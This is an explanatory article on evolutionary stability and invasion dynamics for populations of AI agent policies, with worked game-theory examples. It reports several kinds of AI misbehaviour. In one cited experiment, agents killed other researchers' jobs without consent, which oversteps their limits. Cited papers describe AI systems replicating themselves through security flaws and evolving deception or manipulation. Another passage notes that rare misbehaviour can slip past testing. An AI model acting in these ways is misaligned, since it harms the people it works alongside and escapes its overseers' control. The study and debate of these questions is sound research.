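# Evolutionary stability as a test for populations of AI agent policies

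## What does it mean for a population of AI policies to resist invasion?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members follow different rules of behaviour, where rules that do better than the others become more common. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain why animals fight the way they do, and economists, sociologists and philosophers later applied it to markets, customs and norms. Its best-known concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which is roughly a rule that, once nearly everybody follows it, does better than any rare alternative. Some AI researchers now apply the same tools to groups of AI agents. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes a population's resilience against adversarial invaders as "a vital benchmark for multi-agent safety". So far, using this resilience as a benchmark is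 a research idea, not an established standard.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) sets up a laboratory where 4 to 16 researchers share one overnight budget of tokens, the units in which providers meter the use of a language model. The budget is too small for all their work. Each researcher has an AI agent that submits jobs, and the software lets any agent shrink or kill anybody's job. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank colleagues' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

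In a case the experiment did not include, every researcher starts with an agent that leaves other people's jobs alone, and then one switches to an agent that kills them. Her jobs finish, her neighbours notice, and a few of them switch too. Whether the new agent takes over the laboratory or dies out depends on how well it does among considerate agents, how well it does once it starts meeting copies of itself, and whether the considerate agents respond in any way. A takeover might not be bad, since episodes with this kind of interference usually scored higher for the group as a whole than episodes of the same scenario without it, perhaps because some of the killed jobs were worthless. The worrying invader is an exploitative one, which gains by leaving its partners worse off than they would be with their own kind.

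Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) argue in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that training every agent to be nice is often not enough to avoid the problem, because each agent acts for a particular person or firm. A purchasing agent that splits the difference when a better deal is available fails its owner. Cooperation between such agents, they argue, has to come from incentives that benefit both sides, so whether it lasts depends on the payoffs.

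### Games, residents and invaders

In game theory, a game is any situation in which one party's result depends on what the others do. A party's payoff is a number that measures its result. A policy, which game theorists call a "strategy", is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The resident is the policy that nearly every agent in a population uses, and an invader (biologists say "mutant") is a different policy that enters in small numbers.

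The payoffs for AI agents seldom come from a formula. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of work in which researchers run agents against each other in simulation and average the scores. Its running example is a series of auctions with three bidders and three bidding policies, where the payoff table comes from 10,000 simulations of each distinct combination of policies. A table like this covers only the policies included in it, so a finding that a population is stable applies only to invasion by those policies.

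This test comes from a puzzle about why animals hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer don't attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The accepted explanation was that restraint benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that selection between groups could be strong enough to produce restraint, and looked for an advantage to the individual. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies. Hawks, which always use dangerous tactics, scored an average of −19.5 against other Hawks. Mice, which flee as soon as they meet a dangerous move, averaged +19.5 against Hawks. A Mouse born into a population of Hawks would therefore do better than the Hawks, so the population could not last.

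Maynard Smith had already set out the concept in a 1972 essay, where he credited his co-author. "Dr Price is better at having ideas than at publishing them," he wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*). R. A. Fisher had used the same style of reasoning in 1930 to explain why most mammals have about as many males as females. Parents who produce more of the scarcer sex have more grandchildren on average, so that sex becomes more common until the numbers even out.

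### The two conditions

Four payoffs describe what happens when a resident policy faces one particular invader.

| | Meeting a resident | Meeting an invader |
|---|---|---|
| A resident earns | a | b |
| An invader earns | c | d |

Maynard Smith and Price's definition has two conditions, and an ESS has to satisfy both against every alternative policy:

- **Equilibrium condition:** a ≥ c. An invader facing residents earns no more than residents earn with each other.
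- **Stability condition:** if a = c, then b > d. If the invader ties against residents, residents must do better against invaders than invaders do among themselves.

Both follow from a short piece of algebra, which *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review of the field, sets out in full. Let invaders make up a share ε of a large population in which everyone meets partners at random. A resident then earns (1 − ε)a + εb on average and an invader earns (1 − ε)c + εd, so the resident's lead is

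(1 − ε)(a − c) + ε(b − d).

When ε is tiny, nearly every meeting is with a resident, so the sign of a − c determines the outcome. If a is larger than c, rare invaders do worse than residents, whatever the values of b and d. If a equals c, the first term is zero and the outcome depends on the few meetings with invaders.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium condition, a ≥ c, means that the resident policy is in Nash equilibrium with itself, so every ESS is a Nash equilibrium. A strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who deviates alone does worse, is always an ESS when both sides use the same policy, because a is then greater than c and the stability condition doesn't apply.

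A population at a Nash equilibrium can still be invaded, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows. Two agents earn 2 each if both use the first of two policies, and 1 each in every other combination. The first policy could be a negotiation protocol that helps only when both agents support it. If everyone uses the second policy, no agent gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But no agent loses by switching either. If a few agents adopt the protocol by accident, any two of them that meet earn 2 each, while everyone else still earns 1. In the notation of the table, a = c = 1, b = 1 and d = 2, so the stability condition fails. This invasion is beneficial, but the payoffs would be the same for colluding agents that profit only from each other and leave honest partners unharmed.

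A policy can be an ESS and still be bad for the population, as a simple donation game shows. Each of two players can cooperate, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises their partner's by 3, or defect, which changes neither. Two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the partner does. When the players meet only once, a population of defectors has a = 0 and a lone cooperator has c = −1, so always defecting is an ESS, even though everyone would be better off if all of them cooperated. A population of cooperators has a = 2 and a lone defector has c = 3, so defectors can invade.

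### Ties and neutral invaders

An invader that does exactly as well as the resident, with a = c and b = d, is a neutral invader. Selection neither removes nor spreads it, so its share changes only by chance, which biologists call drift. A resident that no rare invader can beat, although some may tie with it, is neutrally stable, or a "weak ESS". In some games, no strategy is more stable than this. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no ESS. Its only Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and an invader that always plays rock does as well as a resident playing that mix, because both average 0 against the resident and against the invader.

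The 1973 paper shows why a tie may not be harmless. Maynard Smith and Price called one of their five strategies, Retaliator, an ESS. A Retaliator fights by the conventional rules and hits back if its opponent uses dangerous tactics. They noted that no other strategy did better against it, "though Mouse does equally well". In their table, Retaliators and Mice earn 29.0 in every combination, since neither ever starts a dangerous fight. Under the paper's later, precise definition, Retaliator is therefore only neutrally stable, and Mouse is its neutral invader.

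Mice can therefore accumulate, and this can open the population to invasion by another strategy in the table, Prober-Retaliator, which occasionally tries a dangerous move and continues if the opponent does not hit back. Against Retaliators it scores 26.9, less than the 29.0 they score themselves, so it cannot invade a pure Retaliator population. Against Mice, which do no harm but never hit back, it scores 56.7. If Mice make up a share m of the population, a rare Prober-Retaliator scores 26.9 + 29.8m, which exceeds 29.0 once m passes about 7%. Maynard Smith and Price give the same 7% as the point beyond which Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator.

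For AI policies, neutral invasion seems to merit more attention than outright defeat, because a neutral invader is hard to detect. As long as all its partners cooperate, an agent that has lost its willingness to retaliate behaves identically to one that has kept it, so monitoring a peaceful population cannot distinguish the two.

### The replicator equation

The ESS conditions concern a snapshot: nearly everyone uses one policy, and a few use another. They do not describe how the shares change over time. For that the usual tool is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. If xᵢ is the share of policy i, fᵢ its average payoff in the present population, and F the average payoff of everybody, then

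dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − F).

A policy's share of the population grows in proportion to its current size and to how far the policy's payoff exceeds the average. This growth doesn't require births and deaths. Suppose each agent's owner occasionally looks at one other randomly chosen agent and, if that agent earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this copying rule produces the replicator equation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* uses the same equation, with payoffs from recorded games between language models with three different personas.

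With only two policies, the equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x) times the payoff advantage of the policy whose share is x. In the one-shot donation game, defectors always earn exactly 1 more than cooperators. Starting from 1% of the population, defectors reach 99% after about 9.2 units of time, as the average payoff falls from 1.98 to 0.02.

If the population contains no defectors, however, their share stays at zero, because imitation cannot spread a policy that nobody uses. The all-cooperator population is therefore a rest point, a state that the equation leaves unchanged, and an observer would see no change until the first defector arrived. This is the best argument for testing a population by deliberately introducing invaders, instead of concluding that it is safe because it has not changed.

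The rest points that matter are attractors, which a population returns to after a small disturbance. The hawk-dove game, a simplified version of the animal contests, has an attractor where hawks and doves coexist. Two players contest a prize worth 2. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk facing a dove takes all of it, and the dove gets 0. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury worth −4, so each gets −1 on average. If hawks make up a share h of the population, a hawk averages 2 − 3h and a dove averages 1 − h. Hawks do better than doves when h is below 1/2 and worse when it is above, so the population returns to h = 1/2. Everyone there averages 0.5, half of what they would get in a population of only doves.

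This mixture satisfies both ESS conditions. Against a resident that plays hawk half the time, every possible invader earns 0.5, so the equilibrium condition holds only as a tie. The stability condition then requires the resident to earn more against the invader than the invader earns against its own kind. The resident earns 1.5 against a pure dove, which earns 1 against another dove, and −0.5 against a pure hawk, which earns −1 against another hawk. "Half hawk" can mean a single policy that tosses a coin or two policies with half the population each. Biologists call the first an evolutionarily stable strategy and the second an evolutionarily stable state. In a market for AI agents, the first would be one product that randomises, and the second would be two rival products with equal shares.

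Every ESS is an attractor of the replicator equation. When there are only two pure policies to choose from, the reverse holds too. With three it can fail, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives a counterexample with these payoffs to the row policy:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Policy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Policy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When each policy makes up a third of the population, all three earn 2/3. This equal mixture is an attractor, because the population spirals back to it after a small disturbance. However, it is not an ESS. If the mixture is treated as a resident policy and policy 1 invades, both earn 2/3 against the resident. Stability then requires the resident to earn more against policy 1 than policy 1 earns against itself, but the resident earns −4/3 and policy 1 earns 0. A population can therefore be dynamically stable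 without passing the ESS test, so failing the test does not prove that the population will move away from its current mix.

The definition of an ESS is also limited because it considers only one invader at a time. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju, 2012) shows that two invaders can persist together in a population that would drive out either one alone. Its example carries over to hawk-dove. If pure hawks and pure doves enter a population of coin-tossers in equal numbers, the overall share of hawkish play stays at one half and everyone earns 0.5. The resident policy loses no ground, but it no longer has the advantage that would push the newcomers out. The paper also proves that only a pure policy, one that does not randomise, can be stable against several invaders at once, and that a policy which withstands any two invaders will withstand any number.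 A test for stability against multiple invaders therefore needs to consider only pairs.

### How many invaders does it take?

"Sufficiently rare" is a vague phrase, and for a practical test one would like a number. It comes from the resident's lead, (1 − ε)(a − c) + ε(b − d). Suppose the resident wins when invaders are rare (a > c), but invaders do better with each other than residents do against them (d > b). The lead then shrinks as ε grows, and it reaches zero when (1 − ε)(a − c) = ε(d − b). Solving for ε gives the invasion barrier:

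ε* = (a − c) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

Below the threshold share ε*, the invader dwindles, and above it the invader takes over. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, expresses the same threshold as the smallest share the resident needs to persist, 1 − ε*. If a > c and b ≥ d, there is no threshold, because the resident does better than the invader at any share.

The donation game becomes more hopeful when the same two players meet repeatedly. Let them play ten rounds, and let the resident policy be tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever its partner did last. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 10 × 2 = 20 each. A player who always defects gains 3 from tit-for-tat in the first round and nothing afterwards, so it finishes with 3, and tit-for-tat finishes with −1. Two defectors earn 0. So a = 20, b = −1,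 c = 3 and d = 0, and

ε* = 17 / (17 + 1) = 17/18, or about 94%.

Tit-for-tat resists invasion until defectors make up more than 94% of the population. This threshold is high mostly because the players meet for many rounds. For a game of n rounds, the same calculation gives a threshold of (2n − 3)/(2n − 2), which is 50% for two rounds and 87.5% for five. In a single-round game, tit-for-tat always cooperates, so it has no protection against defectors.

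Always defecting is also stable here, because a population of defectors keeps out tit-for-tat players until their share exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6%. Each policy therefore resists rare invasion by the other, and which one a population ends up with depends on its history. Defection is much easier to overturn, since defectors can take over a tit-for-tat population only once they make up more than 17/18 of it, or about 94.4%.

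In games with finitely many pure policies, a true ESS has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a uniform invasion barrier, a single share below which every invader loses. Tit-for-tat has no such barrier in this game, so the 94% cannot be read as a general safety margin. For example, a policy can play tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defect in the tenth, when no one can punish it. Against tit-for-tat it earns 9 × 2 + 3 = 21, one more than the residents earn with each other, so it spreads from any share, however small. Hiding the length of the game, so that no player knows which round is the last, removes this invader. A policy that always cooperates can also get in, as a neutral invader, and is harder to keep out than the last-round defector.

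## Are deployed AI policies under selection at all?

The calculations so far assume that a policy that gets higher payoffs also becomes more common. Among animals, this happens through births and deaths. Software spreads only when somebody copies it or it copies itself, and if the copying doesn't depend on payoffs, the ESS conditions can't be used to predict which policies will spread. Suppose a bank runs one customer-service agent on ten thousand machines and replaces it every spring with whatever its managers have bought. If the managers choose without regard to payoffs, a rival could outscore that agent in every encounter without becoming more common.

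### Variation, heredity and differential copying

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three requirements for natural selection in 1970: members of a population must differ (variation), copies must resemble their originals (heredity), and the differences must affect how many copies each member leaves (differential copying). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich discuss how far AI meets these requirements in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). Selection doesn't require genes or a blind process, so a farmer choosing which bulls breed can cause it, just as a drought can. A policy's fitness is whatever determines how fast it spreads, which for AI is usually a proxy such as user satisfaction, profit or adoption.

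AI policies can meet the requirements in several ways. In the simplest, a user switches to another assistant because a friend gets better results with it, and researchers have simulated users who imitate each other in this way. Everyone who switches receives the same model, so heredity is close to perfect. Firms can also copy each other's system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. A developer may train its next model on records of successful tasks, which passes on whatever habits produced the successes. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, anyone can modify them and republish the result. *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) sorts the possibilities into copying, modification and imitation, and counts even a model trained from scratch as a descendant if it reuses a successful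 architecture or dataset.

Heredity is the requirement most likely to be only partly met. Suppose a firm copies a rival's aggressive negotiating prompt but runs it on a different model, and the resulting agent is less aggressive. If adopters copy the aggressive agent 10% more often than the resident, but only 90% of the copies stay aggressive, then each round of copying multiplies the number of aggressive agents by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 relative to the resident. The behaviour dies out despite its higher payoff. If 95% of the copies stay aggressive, the factor is 1.045 and the behaviour spreads.

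Policies can compete without being under selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, distinguishes selection pressures from competitive pressures, which can exist even where nothing adapts. It describes selection on AI at two levels. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors in training, resembles the development of a single organism. The choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban resemble the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. In 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues considered gradient descent the most salient pressure on the most powerful systems, and wrote that replacement based on performance after deployment could become more relevant.

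How closely copying follows payoff is the intensity of selection, which Hammond and colleagues call crucial for predicting outcomes. In a common model, an owner compares her agent with somebody else's and switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the other agent's lead in payoff and β is the intensity. If Δ is 1 and β is 5, she switches 99% of the time. If β is 0.1, she switches 52.5% of the time, while an owner who already has the better agent switches to the worse one 47.5% of the time. The better agent still gains on average, but so slowly that in a small population luck may decide the matter. Researchers can measure β, although a value measured in one population usually doesn't carry over to another.

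### Does competition favour selfish AI?

The best-known argument that AI is, or soon will be, subject to natural selection is Dan Hendrycks's. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition among corporations and militaries will produce agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, and that organisations that hold back will lose ground to those that do not. Animals do help their relatives and repay favours, but, as Boudry and Friederich summarise his view, such cooperation is unlikely to protect humans from AIs that surpass them in every respect.

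"Selfish" is a technical term here for any behaviour that helps a system propagate at others' expense, whether or not the system has any intentions. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces human control. They also describe a "survival of the most addictive", in which platforms keep whatever holds their users' attention and drop the rest.

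Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, raised an early objection to this verbal argument. It asked why Hendrycks had not used a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have so many. The objection seems right. Even the small models in the previous section show something the verbal argument leaves out, which is that equally fierce competition may or may not reward selfishness, depending on the game. Defectors take over in the one-shot donation game, but in the ten-round version a rare defector does far worse than the tit-for-tat players around it. So even if AI policies meet all of Lewontin's requirements, it doesn't follow that the exploitative ones will win.

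### Breeders, ecosystems and domestication

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry revived the argument in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They write that cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation reliably appear in the ecosystem scenario, even in very simple systems. In the program Tierra, for example, small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

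Boudry and Friederich had already drawn a similar distinction, between domestication and "going feral", and used it against Hendrycks. The distinction depends on who controls reproduction. Dogs satisfy Lewontin's requirements as fully as wolves do, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not breeding those that bit people. They argue that Hendrycks establishes that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild.

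They also think that AI departs from textbook evolution in other ways, because developers borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent, and sometimes redesign a whole system at once instead of in small steps. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) leaves random mutation out of its model because an AI that designs its successor directs the change, whereas mutations in DNA are random and roughly reversible. These differences matter little for the ESS conditions, which concern whether an invader spreads, not where it came from. They matter more for methods that assume policies change in small steps.

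Müller and colleagues object to comparing AI selection with breeding when nobody is in charge. With open weights, they argue, copying is easy and thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors shape what succeeds, which looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that selection happens at several stages. A developer may select for docility, and a downstream platform for engagement or for getting past filters. In the 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Countless farmers produced the medieval crop varieties, and their different tastes made convergence on one type less likely. If a platform breeds for addictiveness, Boudry argues, the harm comes from the platform's pursuit of profit, as it does with cigarettes.

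That is a good answer to the fear that AI will evolve a drive for self-preservation, but a poor one to the fear of exploitative invaders. In the donation game, a single breeder who owned the whole population would keep the cooperators, because they earn more as a group. But if each agent has a separate owner who copies whichever agent earns more, the owners end up with defectors and are all worse off, even though each chose deliberately. Boudry and Friederich concede something close to this when they write that market competition can lead to outcomes "not intended by any of the actors". They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and mention dogs bred to be vicious towards everyone but their guardian. An exploitative purchasing agent would similarly serve its owner at the expense of others.

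Boudry condensed his case into a letter, which the journal published with a reply in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) first appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that uncertainty is no reason to wait when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They then argue that human-controlled breeding can go wrong too, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that deception gives an AI leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to replicate with variation. On how close the danger is, they cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, or copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say that it opens the way to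 the ecosystem scenario.

If a policy misbehaves in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 independent conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no misbehaviour. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people will judge AI by its outward behaviour, but notes that breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but breeders never released a million copies of one animal within a week, as developers can with an AI policy.

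Boudry's stronger reply is that a moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more descendants if the patterns fool birds, whereas for a deployed language model "nothing about its future propagation depends on" whom it fools. He thinks a model that seems to deceive is continuing the kind of story it has read. His claim about propagation holds for a model whose maker ignores how its conversations turn out, but not for a sales agent that a firm keeps, and other firms copy, because it closes deals by misleading customers. Deception then spreads because it is profitable for the firms, whether or not the model wants anything. Boudry remarks elsewhere that laboratories retrain models that deceive. By the same process, this retraining selects against deception, but only when the laboratory notices it.

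Both sides think that blind selection on AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. A new policy can invade a population long before blind selection arrives, because invasion requires only that owners copy policies that work well for them.

### A market of twenty arithmetic agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a population designed to meet Lewontin's requirements. The researchers gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, for example "What is (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936)?" All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off, and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 per answer, right or wrong. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.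 The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent.

The experiment was run ten times in each of two markets. One market fined an agent 500 for a wrong answer, so a correct answer earned 100 and a wrong one lost 400. An agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even, and three wrong answers at the start were enough to ruin it. The other market had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token the agent wrote. An agent broke even there at 100 tokens per problem, and one that used 309, the average at the start, went bankrupt in the fifth round.

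The agents did not plan how the populations changed. Their prompts did not mention payment or bankruptcy, they had no memory and received no feedback, and the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about what the market rewarded.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
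| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The surviving prompts from the first market include instructions to work step by step and "double-check your calculations". Those from the second include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs of the token market, the whole final population descended from one of the 20 original agents.

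The bottom row of the table shows the neutral condition, in which the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen members of the population. This keeps variation and heredity but makes copying independent of results, so any steady change must come from the rewriting. Without such a control, a language model's tendency to rewrite prompts in a particular way could be mistaken for natural selection. Pilgrim and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, on the evolution of cooperation among language-model agents, could not rule this out.

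Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for twelve tests (p = 0.117, against 0.039 before), but with only ten runs that is weak evidence of no effect. Claude may well make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, and longer working improves arithmetic. If so, about half of the 57-point rise in the first market would have happened without selection. The rest does look like selection, since the final accuracy of 94% is significantly higher than 67%. Token use in that market did not rise significantly more than in the neutral condition. The comparison strengthens the result in the token market, where accuracy fell 27 points, from 37% to 10%, and ended 57 points below the neutral condition's 67%.

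Accuracy collapsed in the token market because it is a correlated trait, one that changes when selection acts on something else, in this case token use. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more tokens were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so it existed before selection and comes from the model doing arithmetic by writing out the steps. If the relationship is roughly linear, a market that picks parents whose token use is one standard deviation below average also picks parents whose accuracy is about 0.82 standard deviations below average, and the new agents inherit both traits.

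This counts against the reassuring version of the domestication argument. People set the rules of the token market, yet selecting for cheap answers produced useless ones. Similarly, a firm that copies whichever negotiating agent finishes fastest might end up with one that no longer honours agreements, if speed and bad faith happen to go together in the underlying model. A test that tries only invaders designed to exploit would not include that agent.

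The experiment used only one model and one type of task, and a real customer who checked the answers would soon stop paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that in many domains checking is impossible or nobody does it. For the question of invasion, the main limitation is that the agents never interacted, so an agent's earnings did not depend on what its neighbours did. In the payoff table for residents and invaders, a therefore equals b and c equals d. The stability condition then adds nothing, because the policy that scores higher does better at any share of the population and there is no invasion barrier. Evolutionary game theory is needed only when a policy's success depends on which other policies are present, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. The experiment shows that ordinary market rules can put language-model agents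 under selection, but it does not test whether one policy can resist invasion by another.

### Which deployments qualify

An invasion test is informative about a deployment's future only if the deployment meets all of Lewontin's requirements and its agents interact with each other. The table applies these conditions to some typical cases.

| Deployment | Do policies differ? | Do copies keep the behaviour? | Does copying follow results? |
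|---|---|---|---|
| One operator runs a single fixed agent everywhere | No | Yes | No |
| A regulator or contract dictates the agent | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Users choose among rival assistants | Yes | Almost perfectly | If users can see results and switch |
| Firms copy successful prompts and settings | Yes | Less well on a different model | Yes |
| A developer trains on what succeeded | Yes | In part | Yes, after the developer's filtering |
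| People modify and republish open weights | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by many different standards |
| Agents copy themselves | If the copies vary | Yes | Yes, with no person choosing |

The first two rows fail. An invader can still exploit the bank's customer-service agents, but that is a security problem, and the invader's success does not make the bank adopt it. The operator controls which policies are copied, so the agents' policy does not have to be evolutionarily stable to keep an invader from spreading.

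User choice among assistants is a borderline case of selection. If people pick an assistant because it came with their phone or is cheap, they select for distribution and price, and not for its conduct towards other agents unless the two are correlated. A payoff table based on negotiation results would then wrongly predict which assistant spreads. Adoption should track earnings much more closely where owners can see what their agents earn, as they can with trading, purchasing or sales agents. Shared prompts and open weights are the clearest cases of selection among today's deployments, because people can easily modify them and no single party controls the copying.

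Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to Müller and colleagues, propose a similar check for regulators. They would ask whether each deployment can create new instances of itself, whether prompts, memories or tools persist from one instance to the next, what makes them vary, what rewards act on them, and which outside systems they can reach. Rana and Singh are concerned with loops that run without people, so their list would miss a market in which human owners do all the copying, even though such a market is just as open to invasion. But they also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of which prompt, memory or modified model descends from which. With earnings data, those records would let someone measure how faithfully behaviour passes from copy to copy and how closely copying follows payoff, both of which are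 still guesswork for most deployments.

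## How is invasion fitness calculated, and where do small changes of policy lead?

When owners copy whatever earns more, the fate of a new policy depends first on how well it does while it is still rare. Let A(y, x) be the average payoff of an agent that uses policy y when its partner uses policy x. The invasion fitness of y in a population of x is

A(y, x) − A(x, x),

which is the invader's payoff against residents minus what residents earn from each other, or c − a in the payoff table for residents and invaders. If it is positive, the invader spreads, and if it is negative, the invader dies out. If it is exactly zero, the stability condition decides.

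In a one-shot game, the payoff table gives both numbers. In a repeated game, each agent reacts to the other, so the payoffs depend on how play unfolds over many rounds.

### From four probabilities to a payoff

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round, which has four possible outcomes. Four numbers therefore describe the policy: the agent's probability of cooperating after both agents cooperated, after only it cooperated, after only its partner cooperated, and after neither did. In that order, tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0). *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) describes how to calculate a payoff from these numbers when agents sometimes make mistakes.

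In this version of the donation game, cooperating still costs 1 and gives the partner 3, but there is no last round. Suppose the residents are tit-for-tat agents that make the wrong move 1% of the time, so their policy is (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01). The invader is more forgiving and cooperates 10% of the time after its partner defects, so its policy is (0.99, 0.10, 0.99, 0.10). If only the invader cooperated in the previous round, it cooperates next with probability 0.10, while the resident, whose partner cooperated, does so with probability 0.99. Both therefore cooperate with probability 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099. The other entries are calculated the same way.

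| Previous round | Next: both cooperate | Next: only the invader | Next: only the resident | Next: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Only the invader | 0.0990 | 0.0010 | 0.8910 | 0.0090 |
| Only the resident | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| Neither | 0.0010 | 0.0990 | 0.0090 | 0.8910 |

This is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Over many rounds, the share of time the pair spends in each state settles to a long-run distribution, the four shares that one more round leaves unchanged. Here both agents cooperate 72.0% of the time, only the invader cooperates 13.2% of the time, only the resident 12.5%, and neither 2.3%. The invader's payoffs in these four states are 2, −1, 3 and 0, so it averages 1.68 per round.

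Two tit-for-tat agents do much worse together. One mistake makes them take turns retaliating, and another can leave them both defecting, so in the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of cooperating and defecting. They average (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1, half of what they would earn without mistakes. The forgiving invader's invasion fitness is 1.68 − 1 = 0.68, so it spreads.

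The mistakes also make the calculation well defined. Baek and colleagues explain that mistakes make every entry in the table positive, which guarantees a single long-run distribution. Without mistakes, two tit-for-tat agents would cooperate, defect or alternate for ever, depending on their opening moves.

The method extends to somewhat longer memories. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe, 2024) studies agents that remember N rounds, for which the chain has 4ᴺ states. Three rounds of memory give 64 states, but twenty give about 1.1 trillion. Nobody can write out the table for a language-model agent that rereads a long transcript before each move, so researchers have to simulate games instead.

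### Following small changes

The same calculation works for smaller steps. Let x be a number that describes the resident policy, such as its probability of forgiving a defection. The selection gradient D(x) is the rate at which invasion fitness rises as an invader's number y moves up from x:

D(x) = ∂A(y, x)/∂y, evaluated at y = x.

If D(x) is positive, invaders with a slightly higher number spread, and if it is negative, those with a slightly lower number spread. Hauert notes in *Evolutionary Dynamics* that when the difference between invader and resident is small enough, an invader that can spread replaces the resident. It then becomes the resident that the next invader faces. Adaptive dynamics models this sequence of replacements with the equation dx/dt = mD(x), where m depends on how often changes arise and how large they are.

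For the tit-for-tat agents with 1% mistakes, the gradient for forgiveness is about 24.5, so an invader that forgives 1.1% of defections instead of 1% gains about 0.024 per round. If only forgiveness can change, the gradient stays positive until it reaches zero, when agents forgive about 66% of defections. At that point every invader, even one that always defects, earns 1.97 against residents, the same as residents earn against each other.

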